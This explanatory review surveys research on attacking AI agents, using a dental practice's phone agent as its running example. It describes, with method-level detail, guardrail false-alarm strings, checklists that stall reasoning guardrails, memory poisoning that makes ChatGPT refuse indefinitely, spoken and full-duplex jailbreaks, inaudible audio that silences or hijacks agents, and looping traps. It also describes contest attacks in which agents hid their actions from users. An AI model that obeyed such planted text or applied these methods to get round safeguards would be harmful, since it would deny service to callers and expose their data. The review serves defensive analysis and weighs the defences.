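An attacker can also cause false alarms on purpose. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, wrote a program that starts with an openly harmful request and repeatedly replaces or deletes parts of it. It favours versions that are shorter and look less harmful but still trigger the guardrail. With access to the weights of Llama Guard 3, an open guardrail from Meta, the program found strings of about 30 characters that made the guardrail block over 97 per cent of safe requests when added to the end of them. Without access to the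 weights, it found strings that got up to 87 per cent blocked. Against GPT-4o, which is itself trained to refuse, the strings got less than 16 per cent blocked.

A caller who used such a string would block only himself. To block other people, an attacker has to get the string into their requests, for example by tampering with a template that their software adds to every message. In the dentist's case, an attacker might type it into the booking form under a patient's name, and the guardrail would then block the agent whenever it opened that appointment.

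Zhang and colleagues also tried other researchers' defences against jailbreaks. These made the attack less successful, but with some of them the guardrail caught fewer than 30 per cent of harmful requests and blocked more than 10 per cent of safe ones.

Some newer guardrails are language models that write an analysis before approving each action. The agent has to wait for the verdict, so an attacker can stall it by making the analysis longer. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with text that imitates a guardrail's own checklist. The text lists categories of risk, with instructions to write several entries under each and take no shortcuts. The guardrail fills in the list as if it were part of its task. On eight of the best-known model families and guardrails, this made the analyses 13 to 63 times as long, whereas six older attacks, including OverThink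 and ReasoningBomb, lengthened them by at most 20 per cent. An irrelevant puzzle has little effect because a guardrail can inspect it without solving it.

In the worst case, an attack carried in a message between two agents made a single check take more than 12 minutes, 148 times as long as normal. When the text arrived as the user's own instruction, checks took only 1.6 times as long on average, so a caller would cause more delay by planting the text where the agent will read it than by saying it.

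A deployer who sets a time limit on the guardrail also has to decide what happens when a check doesn't finish. Zhou and colleagues gave an agent ten shopping tasks on a test website, and it completed five when it wasn't under attack. Under attack, with a 30-second limit and a rule to block unchecked actions, the system blocked 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed three tasks. With a rule to allow unchecked actions, the agent completed six tasks but also submitted a payment that the guardrail hadn't reviewed.

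The paper's conclusion that the attacker wins either way holds if the deployer applies one rule to every tool, but a practice could choose a different rule for each. If a check times out, the program could still let the agent list free appointments but refuse to let it open a patient's record. The attacker could then delay some calls, but this would not shut down the booking line or expose private data.

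Replacing the guardrail with a more capable model may not help. Zhou and colleagues argue that stronger models produce longer analyses because they follow the false checklist more closely. Their own results are mixed, since one attack text in the web tests slowed GPT-4o-mini by a factor of 27.6 and the stronger DeepSeek-R1 by a factor of 6.9.

### Refusal that outlasts the conversation

A refusal normally ends with the conversation, but it can recur if the agent has memory. ChatGPT, for example, can save notes about a user and read them in later conversations, so a false note can keep causing refusals after the attack is over.

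In 2024, *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, showed that hidden instructions in a document could make ChatGPT stop answering a user's questions. When ChatGPT read the document, it saved a false memory that the user wanted a maintenance notice in reply to every question. It then gave that notice in every new conversation until the user found and deleted the memory. The only warning was a small message that the memory had been updated.

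The blogger demonstrated this on their own account, and there was no known victim. Embrace The Red reports that OpenAI classed such attacks as a "model safety issue" rather than a security issue. The post mentions no fix, and it is unclear whether this route still works. Users could protect themselves by deleting suspicious notes or switching memory off.

A business's customers have no such control. If the dentist's agent kept notes on each patient, a false note could make it turn a patient away every time she called, and she would have no way to see why. If all callers shared one memory, a single false note could make the agent turn every caller away. The practice would need to let staff inspect and delete notes, and to keep one caller's words out of the notes used for another.

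### Keeping a helpful agent busy

A caller can stall a dental practice's agent with a long story, without using a puzzle or planted text. He mentions an old filling, asks whether Tuesday is possible, remembers that his sister visits on Tuesdays, and asks about Wednesday. Each of the agent's replies is reasonable. Refusing at any one point would look rude, so the agent's training and the practice's instructions both favour another helpful answer.

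A human receptionist can see the second line flashing and will hurry the conversation along. An agent's model receives only the context of its own call, which doesn't show that another caller is waiting unless the program adds a message about the other line.

A confused customer can produce almost the same transcript as a prankster. A patient with memory loss may ask for the price three times, and an anxious one may choose a day, change her mind and talk about a bad experience from years ago. In a cascade, the model receives only the transcript, without the fear in her voice or the prankster's friends laughing in the background. If the program checks for new information, such as a name or a preferred day, the prankster can also adapt by supplying a little at a time.

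Even a good detector would mostly flag the wrong people, because time-wasters are probably rare. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 callers are wasting time, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of genuine callers. For every 1,000 callers, it would flag four or five time-wasters and about 50 genuine callers, so only about 8 per cent of those flagged would be time-wasters.

### The cost of ending calls early

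The simplest remedy is a time limit in the program, which no caller can persuade the agent to lift. But the length of a call is weak evidence of its purpose. People who stammer, speak a second language, or use a relay service in which an operator types and reads out the conversation may need much longer to make the same booking. The limit can do more harm to a patient who struggled to make the call and may not try again than to a prankster, who can redial.

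Limiting calls from each phone number makes redialling harder, but a prankster can withhold their number or use another phone. A strict limit would also lock out most residents of a care home where forty people share one number.

The practice could instead apply a limit only when both lines are in use. A long call does little harm beyond its running cost while another line is free. The practice could also pay for a third line, which would make it harder for two callers to block everyone else.

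Whether to hang up depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the caller is wasting time, *W* the harm of letting a time-waster continue, and *G* the harm of cutting off a genuine caller. Hanging up reduces the expected harm only if:

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *W*)

If cutting off a patient is 50 times as bad as losing a few more minutes to a prankster, the practice should hang up only when it is more than 98 per cent sure. The detector's 8 per cent is far below that. Cutting off a patient with a spreading infection could be far more than 50 times as bad.

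The agent needs much weaker evidence to pass the call to a person, because doing so does a genuine patient little harm and will often help her. A person can hear distress, ask an unexpected question and take responsibility for ending the call. But a prankster who is passed on takes up the time of a member of staff, which is more expensive than the agent's. If the practice has only one receptionist, the prankster may also keep that receptionist from the patients in the waiting room.

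If nobody is available to take the call in the evening, the agent could offer a callback in the morning, or a text message for callers who find the phone difficult, and give the number of an emergency service before hanging up. This frees the line, and most genuine patients would wait a few more hours but keep their appointment. It would still fail patients who are too confused to give a number, so staff at the practice would need to listen to recordings of calls that ended without one.

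## Does speech make an agent easier to manipulate?

Unlike someone typing into a chat window, a person calling a voice agent can mumble, sound desperate, talk over it or hold the phone near a television. The agent also has to reply within seconds, which leaves it little time to reason. But a caller can't paste in a machine-generated string or a long document. A cascaded system also discards the caller's tone of voice, because it converts speech to text before the language model processes it.

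### Ordinary calls already go wrong

Voice agents make many mistakes even with callers who cooperate. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested speech-native models from Google, OpenAI and xAI on 278 customer-service tasks, such as exchanging a purchase or changing a flight. A language model played the caller, writing each line with the hesitations of normal speech, and a synthesiser read the line aloud in one of seven voices.

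In the "clean" condition, callers had American accents and no background noise, and they never interrupted. In the "realistic" condition, the program added other accents, street noise, coughs, interruptions, remarks to other people and gaps in the sound. The researchers scored each call mainly by whether the company's database ended up in the right state.

The three voice agents completed 31 to 51 per cent of tasks in the clean condition and 26 to 38 per cent in the realistic one. GPT-5, which did the same tasks in text and could reason before answering, completed 85 per cent.

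Speech accounts for only part of this gap, because GPT-5 and the voice agents are different models. GPT-4.1, an older text model that doesn't reason before it answers, completed 54 per cent. With clean audio, OpenAI's voice model was only five or six percentage points behind GPT-4.1 in each of the three industries tested, so much of the gap may come from having no time to reason. A voice agent that hands difficult questions to a second model in the background, as GPT-Live does, might close some of it. With realistic audio, however, OpenAI's voice model fell 13 to 31 points behind GPT-4.1, so poor audio alone can greatly reduce performance.

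The effect of unfamiliar accents depends on the model. On the retail tasks, they lowered the score of xAI's model by 18 percentage points and Google's by only one. The accents were synthetic, so these figures are a rough guide. An attacker could put on an accent that an agent handles poorly, but honest callers with that accent would have the same trouble on every call.

Some failures resemble the stalls that attackers try to cause. In one three-minute call about a jigsaw puzzle, the caller answered a question slightly before the agent had finished asking it. The agent stopped talking, as it should, but then stayed silent for five seconds until the caller spoke again. This may have happened because the agent's program decides separately when to stop talking and when to reply. Such a program can stop the agent's speech as soon as it detects a voice, but start a reply only when it judges that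 the caller has finished a turn. If it misses the end of a very short turn, the agent and the caller each wait for the other to speak.

Silence rarely caused a call to fail, though. Two raters examined 91 failed calls and identified the first serious mistake in each. They blamed the agent's transcription in 26 calls, and an unresponsive agent or a failure to detect speech in only five. Agents often failed to record a name or email address even when the caller spelled it out, so they couldn't open the account. Some stopped responding after several failed attempts. The dentist's caller could probably cause the same failures by spelling his name badly.

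Agents also have to decide which sounds to ignore. OpenAI's model ignored only 6 per cent of murmurs, coughs and remarks meant for someone else, so almost any of these sounds could make it respond. Google's model ignored 54 per cent, but its combined score for replying to the caller and giving way to interruptions was 69 per cent, against 100 per cent for OpenAI's. None of the three models tested did well at both ignoring these sounds and responding to the caller. The models date from December 2025 to February 2026, and newer ones may have improved.

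### Attacks that need only a voice

Unlike the tests by Ray and colleagues, *VAmoS Bench* included attackers, and its eleven voice agents withstood direct pressure better than their ordinary mistakes might suggest. They passed all 33 simulated calls in one scenario where the caller tried to bypass the normal procedure, 32 of 33 with a spoken prompt injection, and 29 of 33 where the caller claimed to have already passed an identity check. Calls with an attacker were the easiest type for eight of the eleven agents. One reason may be that refusing a request takes fewer steps than carrying out a complicated one.

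The agents did much worse at withholding small facts. They passed only 13 of 33 calls in which the caller tried to find out which of his security details was wrong, and 11 of 33 in which he tried to get a name or address. For example, a caller might give the dentist's agent a patient's name and a guessed date of birth. If the agent replies that the date doesn't match, it confirms that the person is a patient, and the caller can try another date. Some of these calls may have failed for other reasons, because the agent had to complete the whole call correctly to pass. This kind of leak doesn't depend on speech, since a chat agent could type the same reply.

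Persuasive stories also work when spoken. VoiceJailbreak, a 2024 attack on GPT-4o's voice mode, put forbidden requests inside a fictional narrative. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of security research on audio agents, lists it among attacks whose framing weakened a model's refusals although the harmful aim stayed the same. The survey also cites attacks that varied the speaker's language, accent or style. Changes of accent or style should matter less in a cascade, unless they alter the transcript.

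With a full-duplex agent, the caller can also choose when to speak. In *DuplexJail*, Roh, Chandran and colleagues (2026) put 720 harmful requests to four open models and then played a short recorded phrase that treated the answer as already under way. The phrase was the same for every request, and anyone could say it. The table covers 520 of the requests and the most effective phrase, and gives the percentage of responses that a classifier judged harmful.

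| Model | No added phrase | Phrase one second after the request | Phrase after the model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 6.5 | 40.3 | 31.2 |
| PersonaPlex-RL | 9.4 | 48.7 | 37.9 |
| FLM-Audio | 19.3 | 18.6 | 20.2 |
| BayLing-Duplex | 41.2 | 15.3 | 40.3 |

For the two PersonaPlex models, nearly three-quarters of the increase remained when the phrase came after the reply, as an ordinary follow-up. Interrupting added only about 10 percentage points, and that advantage disappeared on the other 200 requests, which the researchers had not used to choose their phrases. On those requests, PersonaPlex gave harmful responses in 11 per cent of trials without the phrase, 20.5 per cent when the phrase came after one second, and 23.7 per cent when it came after the reply. For these two models, what the caller says therefore seems to matter more than the timing.

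An attacker's choice of words could also backfire. In a preliminary test of eight phrases on PersonaPlex, four raised the rate of harmful responses and four lowered it, including a simple plea that reduced it to zero.

The effect of a different phrase on FLM-Audio depended much more on timing. Added half a second after the request, the phrase raised the rate from 19.3 to 29.6 per cent. When it came a full second after, the rate was 17.3 per cent, slightly below the rate without it. Without an added phrase, FLM-Audio started speaking within half a second in only about 5 per cent of trials, so the earlier phrase usually arrived before the model had said anything. It may have acted as part of the request instead of as an interruption.

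BayLing-Duplex became less harmful when interrupted, but Roh and colleagues point out that an interruption can cut off a harmful answer that the model would otherwise have finished. The result therefore doesn't show that interruptions made the model safer. The baselines are also hard to compare across models because the researchers instructed both PersonaPlex models to refuse harmful requests but couldn't give the other two the same instruction.

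The researchers also tried waiting until the model began to refuse, which they detected by watching its text output for an apology. A caller could do roughly the same by ear. On the larger set of requests, this worked no better than a fixed delay of one second. None of the tests involved a business's agent with tools or a secret prompt, so they don't establish that a caller could get the dentist's agent to reveal the discount rule by talking over it.

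### Attacks that need engineered sound

An attacker with access to a model's weights can compute sounds that no person could produce by speaking. A loud sound hides quieter ones that are close to it in pitch and time, an effect called masking. A recording of speech can therefore contain added noise that listeners won't notice.

In *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (September 2026) used noise hidden in speech to silence an agent modelled on Moshi, an open full-duplex system. Such an agent produces tokens continuously, including tokens that stand for silence while it listens. The attack adds noise to a recording of someone talking. Over 1,000 steps, a program adjusts the noise to make the silence tokens more likely, while keeping it below the level a listener would notice. Other versions of the attack made the agent give a reply of the attacker's choice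 or comply with harmful requests.

An attempt to silence the agent counted as a success if the agent was active for less than 5 per cent of a ten-second period in the recording, or about half a second. Against the undefended agent, 88.4 per cent of attempts succeeded. A program can measure this, so the result doesn't depend on another language model's judgement of what the agent meant. But an agent that is listening while a user speaks at length would also meet the definition. The figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent stays silent for ten seconds when nobody attacks it.

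The proposed defence, PALS, changes how developers train the agent:

1. The agent's encoder turns the caller's sound into lists of numbers, 12.5 times a second. It then replaces each list with the closest entries in fixed tables.
2. During training, PALS adds random noise to each list before the table lookup. It adds the most noise in the directions in which ordinary speech varies most.
3. PALS also adds faint noise to the sound itself, with the same pattern of loudness that an attacker could hide under the speech.
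4. The training then penalises the model if its response to the noisy version differs from its response to the clean one.

The quantity that training tries to make small is:

ordinary training loss + 4 · KL(response to clean sound ‖ response to noisy sound)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero if the model gives each possible next token the same probability in both cases. Minimising it during training therefore teaches the model to ignore small changes in sound without training on any actual attack.

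PALS reduced the success rate of silencing attempts from 88.4 to 11.2 per cent, even though the attacker knew about the defence. The best older defence in the comparison, training the model on simulated attacks, reduced it only to 17.2 per cent and took more than twice as long. PALS had little effect on ordinary use, where the estimated quality of the agent's speech fell from 3.91 to 3.82 and its word error rate rose from 7.4 to 7.7 per cent.

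Shamsaie and Modarressi also prove a guarantee for a slower version of the system, which adds noise 1,000 times and takes the most common decision. They estimate that the guarantee covers only added sound about 26 decibels quieter than the strongest in their attacks, or a twentieth of the amplitude. All the attacks they demonstrated were louder than that, so the evidence that the defence works against them comes only from experiments on one model, and a different attack might do better.

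Computing such a sound would take the dentist's caller a lot of work for little gain, since he can already tie up the line by talking. It would be more serious if someone else could play the sound near an honest patient's phone and silence the agent during her call. The evidence for this is weaker. The researchers simulated playback in rooms only for the attack that forces a chosen reply. That attack's success rate fell from 91.7 per cent to 46.3 per cent in a medium-sized room, and to 29.4 per cent with people talking in the background.

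A phone line would probably weaken the hidden noise further. The attacked agent took in audio at 24,000 samples a second, but Ray and colleagues simulated a phone line at 8,000, a rate that removes the higher pitches. An attacker could try to design the noise to survive this. Wang and colleagues cite audio attacks that still work after lossy compression.

### Voices that are not the caller's

A person near the phone doesn't need to compute anything if the agent will take orders from any voice it picks up. In *Piggybacking on Perception* (July 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues mixed a user's spoken request with a louder command from a second person, often starting the command with words suggesting that the task had changed. They played the mixture to eleven audio models that controlled simulated tools. The table gives average percentages for five of their ten methods.

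| Second sound | Agent followed the second command | Agent completed the user's request |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.0 |
| Command carried on ultrasound | 81.6 | 11.6 |
| Command in another language | 72.4 | 17.1 |
| Command in a dialect | 56.2 | 27.8 |
| Command at a changed speed | 42.3 | 27.1 |
| Whispered command | 5.8 | 22.6 |

Ultrasound requires special equipment, but another person could speak the foreign-language command, so whether an attack uses ordinary or engineered sound isn't a good guide to whether it will succeed. The whisper caused a different kind of harm. Agents seldom obeyed it, but they completed less than a third as many of the users' requests as they did without it. Meaningless noise of the same loudness might have had the same effect.

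Models that understand speech better may also be easier to manipulate. Across all ten methods, Gemini 3 Pro followed the second command 69.1 per cent of the time, compared with 27.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But without interference, Flash-Lite completed 42 per cent of users' requests, while Gemini 3 Pro completed 93 per cent. Flash-Lite may have resisted some attacks only because it couldn't understand the words.

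The proposed defence separates the sound into two tracks and checks whether they come from different speakers. If they do and the quieter track contains meaningful words, it blocks the request. This reduced the success of foreign-language commands from 72.4 to 29.0 per cent. It also blocked 14 per cent of harmless requests with cafeteria noise in the background and 35 per cent of those with meeting noise. On the dentist's line, it might block an elderly patient whose daughter is prompting her from across the room. Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm in such cases, which would add another exchange to a call that may already be slow.

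Telling two speakers apart doesn't settle which of them the agent should obey. Wang and colleagues distinguish who spoke, whether they were addressing the agent, and what they may ask it to do, and find that researchers have mostly studied these problems separately. In the dentist's case, the patient's daughter may be addressing the agent and trying to help, but still have no right to hear her mother's records. A stranger nearby would gain little by speaking up before the patient had proved who she was, because he could ring the practice himself. After that, the agent might treat his requests as hers.

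### Laboratory tests and real phone lines

All these experiments used simulated callers, recordings or sandboxed tools for their main results. A real call also passes through a phone network, a company's call routing and whatever filters the deployer has added. The tool that Zhang presented in August 2026 tests the whole chain by phoning real agents. Its attacks need only ordinary speech, which it produces with a synthetic voice. It checks whether an agent will read out its prompt or disclose information about other callers.

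The project doesn't yet provide any figures to compare with the laboratory results. Neither Zhang's abstract nor the announcement by his employer, ProCircular (2026), gives the number of agents he called or how often the attacks worked, and he doesn't appear to have published results since. Suspicious transcripts alone wouldn't be enough for a useful report, because the tester's speech recogniser can mishear the agent and, as with JustAsk, only a copy of the real prompt would show whether the agent had recited it or made it up.

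*I Called Your AI Agent and It Told Me Everything*, a June conference talk by another security tester (Cardinale, 2026), lists types of attack that text chats don't face. They include manipulating the transcription, persuading through tone of voice, and sending keypad tones. Many phone systems treat keypad tones as commands, so a caller could try that attack with only a phone. The talk's published description gives no success rates.

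Laboratory research also has gaps. According to Wang and colleagues, few researchers have tested whether a spoken attack can pass through several steps, such as a saved note and a later tool call, and end in a real action. Memory attacks are common in research on text agents but rare in research on audio agents. Researchers have also barely tested how crafted speech affects the running costs of a complete agent, from the microphone to the last tool call. Their survey covers devices such as home assistants, cars and robots, so it doesn't establish how far these gaps apply to phone lines, but a dentist would want answers to the same questions.

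None of the studies described here attacked the same agent through both voice and text, which would be the most direct way to test whether speech makes manipulation easier. A cascade suits this test because the tester could type each attack straight into the language model, then speak the same words over a phone line, with the same system prompt and tools. Any consistent difference would have to come from the speech stages, the delays or the line. Ray and colleagues propose adding cascades to their test to separate the effects of voice from those of a model's design, but their test measures performance on ordinary tasks, so an attacker would still have to be added.

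## Do attacks that work on one system work on others?

Suppose the dentist's caller finally gets the agent to reveal its discount rule. He then rings a vet who also has an AI agent on the phone. People who say that attacks "transfer" could mean any of three things about his chances:

- The same words work. He repeats to the vet's agent exactly what he said to the dentist's.
- The same tactic works after rewording. He poses as an auditor again, but changes the story to suit a vet and adapts it to the agent's replies.
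- The same weakness exists everywhere. Both agents can fail for one underlying reason, even if he needs a different approach for each.

To test whether an attack's exact wording works on other systems, researchers have to replay a successful attack on them unchanged. They should also replay it on the original system, because a model's replies vary and the same attack may fail the second time. To test whether a tactic works on other systems, they have to compare attackers who know it with attackers who don't, and give both the same number of attempts.

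The hardest claim to establish is that systems share a weakness, because even an attack that works on every system may succeed for different reasons on each. Researchers also need evidence of the cause, ideally from testing the attack on a system built without the suspected weakness.

### Replaying the same words

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, offered $171,800 in prizes for breaking AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. One agent, a medical clerk, could look up the records of any of 100 patients but was instructed to discuss only the current user's, so it closely resembles the dentist's agent.

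More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4 per cent, succeeded. The paper's own success rates are higher, apparently because they are based on user sessions, each of which could include many attempts. By that measure, attackers succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time when they addressed the agent directly, as a caller does, and 27.1 per cent when they planted instructions in material the agent read.

The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. A single attack made the models break their rules in 20 to 60 per cent of the jobs. With ten attacks, the figure was close to 100 per cent for most models, but only one of the ten had to work, and each was worded differently because the collection held about 107 attacks for each job.

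A follow-up contest measured the transfer of individual attacks more closely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts on 13 models. This time all the attacks were planted text, and in most scenarios the agent also had to hide its actions from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

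The researchers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on the same 13 models and two others. Only 2.5 per cent worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but 53 per cent worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba. None of the attacks that had originally worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, but the 44 that had originally worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

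Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack able to beat a well-defended model exploits a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that contestants could try an idea on several models and improve it as they went, so an attack that eventually beat Opus 4.5 may already have beaten easier models. Forty-four attacks are also a small sample, and a few skilled contestants had a large influence on the results.

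Attacks that had beaten a model often failed when the researchers replayed them on that same model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A single failed replay is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe, particularly if the attacker can hang up and call back.

These replays changed the model but not the job. The caller who moves from a dentist to a vet changes the job too, and some wordings still work after such a change. In the 2025 contest, one template with a blank for the harmful request worked for 45 to 58 per cent of the target behaviours on three Gemini models. In the follow-up, one contestant wrote 63 nearly identical texts telling agents that they were inside a simulation. Together, they worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. The paper calls such groups "universal", but a group needs to cover only three scenarios to qualify.

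Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The newest models resist old wordings much better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks carried over from the contest work less than 1 per cent of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Reflection's report also describes a new three-week contest that targets production agents, including the programs around the models. Results from that contest should be better evidence about deployed systems than results from simulated jobs.

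### Rewording the same tactic

A caller who meets a refusal can try again in different words. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, built an automated attacker, STING, that does this with four language models:

1. The first invents an innocent-looking character and splits a harmful task into stages that each seem reasonable.
2. The second plays the character and asks the target agent to carry out the current stage.
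3. The third checks whether the agent refused. If it didn't, the fourth checks whether it completed the stage.
4. The second uses this feedback to rephrase the request or move on to the next stage.

*How attackers persuade AI agents to break the rules*, an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where most of the work took place, reports 176 scenarios. These are 44 tasks in four wordings each, so the test is less varied than 176 separate tasks would be. The researchers scored the agents with checks such as whether they had called the right tools in the right order. The table gives the average scores out of 100, with higher scores meaning the agent did more of the harmful task.

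| Target model | Single message | STING, up to 5 plans | STING, up to 10 plans | Older chatbot method, up to 5 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 | 2.2 |

Planned conversations roughly doubled the scores of three models from different companies. The gain for Gemini 3 Flash was within the margin of error.

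The comparison favours STING, which kept its best score from up to ten plans, while the single message apparently got one try. But extra tries and turns can't explain the whole gain, because the older method also had several plans and a full conversation, and it did worse than a single message on every model. It was built to draw harmful text out of chatbots, so it may have done little to steer an agent towards the right tool calls. A tactic that works on a chatbot can therefore fail on an agent, even if the same model powers both.

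Changing the language of an attack also has mixed results across models. Earlier studies found that chatbots were easier to manipulate in languages with little training data. When STING attacked in six languages other than English, Urdu made Gemini 3 Flash easier to break, Telugu made Qwen3-Next harder to break, and GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in any of them. However, EPFL reports that switching languages between the stages of an attack could be much more successful.

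STING's tasks were harmful enough that the models often refused them outright. The dentist's discount rule is not dangerous, so these scores don't reliably predict whether the caller would succeed. He could still use the same approach by asking about prices, then about price matching, and then about what other patients had gotten.

Kurakin and colleagues came closer to isolating the value of knowing a tactic. They had 16 AI agents work in teams and share notes as they searched for planted text that would make a target model call an irrelevant but harmless tool. In some runs, the attackers started with a list of tactics that had worked on an older Gemini model. In other runs, they started without a list, and in some of those they saved each new tactic that worked and used it on later tasks. The table gives the percentage of 100 tasks in which they succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash within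 150 tries.

| Model running the attack | No list | List from an older Gemini | No list at first, new tactics saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9 | 27 | 39 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65 | 66 | 95 |

Tactics found on an older model tripled the weaker attacker's success but made almost no difference to the stronger one, which could evidently find good tactics itself. Both attackers gained more from tactics they had just found on the model they were attacking. All the models in this comparison came from Google, so we can't tell from it how well tactics transfer between different companies' models.

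### Does each model fall for a different trap?

An agent usually relies on the same language model to read web pages and documents and to judge when its task is finished, so text in those sources can influence that judgement. In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted text that made agents judge that there was more to do. One type of text said the agent had covered only 60 per cent of a topic, another gave an official-sounding order to check every claim, and a third praised the agent and encouraged it to keep exploring.

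The loop commands in *Breaking Agents* told an agent to repeat itself. These traps instead lower the agent's estimate of its progress, so continuing seems to the agent like the right way to finish the user's task.

Xu and colleagues tried ten types of trap on eight models, using 60 multi-step research or calculation tasks. On average, the traps made the agents take 2.33 times as many steps as usual. The researchers conclude that each model has a distinct pattern of weaknesses. The table groups the models by the trap that prolonged their work the most.

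| Most effective trap | Models, with the increase in steps |
|---|---|
| Praise for each step | Grok-4 (4.37 times), GPT-4o-mini (4.13), DeepSeek-R1 (2.45) |
| A completion target that keeps moving | GPT-4o (4.57), Gemini 3 Pro (2.34) |
| Official-sounding orders | Kimi K2 Thinking (2.80), GLM-5 (1.72) |
| Warnings about wasting earlier effort | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2.74) |

Only four different traps therefore ranked worst across the eight models. For DeepSeek-R1, praise ranked worse than the moving target by just 0.01, far too little to count as a distinct weakness.

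An attacker who used praise on every model despite these differences would have multiplied the number of steps by 2.71 on average. Choosing the best trap for each model in hindsight would have raised that to 3.14. The average factor varied much more across models (from 1.31 for GLM-5 to 3.50 for GPT-4o-mini) than across the ten traps (from 1.99 to 2.71).

Some differences between models do look real. Grok-4 took 3.86 times as many steps as usual when told to verify its claims and then verify the verification, but Kimi K2 Thinking took slightly fewer.

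The paper also presents LoopTrap, an automated attacker. It looks for the target's weak spots by asking four easy questions, each with and without a trap. It then writes traps to suit the task and revises any that fail. Given up to 20 rounds per task, LoopTrap at least doubled the target's number of steps in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the best fixed trap for each model. Without the weak-spot test, it still succeeded in 82 per cent, so most of the improvement came from adapting to the task and revising failed traps. With GLM-5, LoopTrap did better without the test.

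These experiments used simulated tools and put the traps in retrieved text, whereas a caller would have to create the same impression by talking. The effect would also depend on the task. Official-sounding orders made agents take 3.58 times as many steps on technology questions but only 1.68 times as many on mathematics, where an agent can check its answer. An agent can also easily check that an appointment is booked, but a request to find "the best" time gives it no clear point at which to stop.

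### Sounds built on a copy of the target

An attacker who computes a sound has to fit it to a particular model's internals, so there is less reason to expect it to work on other models. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, using a method called AudioHijack. The attacker tampers with a recording that somebody else will give to a voice agent, such as a meeting to transcribe or a voicemail he leaves for a practice whose agent summarises its messages.

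The method requires the weights of an open model:

1. A program makes small changes to a 15-second recording and measures how likely the model then is to begin its reply with a chosen sentence, such as an agreement to download a file.
2. It repeats this thousands of times, with 100 different user requests, so that the sound works whatever the user asks for.
3. It shapes the changes to resemble the echo of a room, which makes them hard for a listener to notice.
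4. When the agent later processes the recording, it produces the chosen sentence and then tends to act on it by calling the tool.

Chen and colleagues used open models from Microsoft and Mistral to create attack sounds, then sent them to three commercial agents that the same companies host. For each kind of misbehaviour, they used 50 attacks that had already worked on the open model. The table gives the percentage that also worked on the hosted agents.

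| Result of the attack | Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral's Voxtral Mini | Mistral's Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the user's request | 98 | 93 | 65 |
| Misuses a tool | 58 | 65 | 41 |
| Repeats a false claim | 83 | 55 | 37 |
| Gives a phishing link | 67 | 52 | 14 |

The first two agents run hosted versions of the models the researchers used to build the sounds, so their tool-misuse rates of 58 and 65 per cent measure how well an attack transfers from a public copy of a model to the company's own service. The rates are lower than on the open versions, possibly in part because the service describes tools to the model differently.

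The success rates on the hosted agents are also higher because the attacks tried there had already worked on the open versions. Attempts at tool misuse succeeded on the open versions about 85 per cent of the time. If the attempts that failed there would also have failed on the hosted agents, the rates for unselected sounds would be around 50 and 56 per cent.

Voxtral Small is a better test of shared components. It has the same audio encoder as Voxtral Mini but a different language model, about eight times as large. The researchers attacked it with the sounds they had built for Voxtral Mini. The shared encoder converts each sound into the same numbers in both systems, but the two language models can respond to those numbers differently.

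Tool misuse fell from 65 to 41 per cent with the different language model, and phishing links fell from 52 to 14 per cent. Attacks that caused refusals carried over best, possibly because a model can refuse a request in many ways, whereas a link has to be exactly right to work.

The result suggests that sharing an encoder is enough for part of an attack to carry over. But Mistral made both models and may have trained them in similar ways, which could also explain some of the effect. Testing the same sounds on a system with a different encoder and the same language model would help separate the two explanations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks don't yet carry over well between models, especially those from different families.

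### One model behind many phone lines

If a dentist and a vet use the same language model for their agents, a way of confusing it about whose instructions to follow may work on both. Different models from the same company also tend to have similar weaknesses, as *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found when it compared related Claude and GPT models.

The caller can rent that model too. He can write a mock system prompt for a dental practice, test his story as often as he likes, and phone the real practice only once it works. The failed attempts would not appear in the practice's call records. Choosing an uncommon model would make this rehearsal harder, but Kurakin and colleagues found that robustness varies widely between models, so an uncommon model could also be an easier target.

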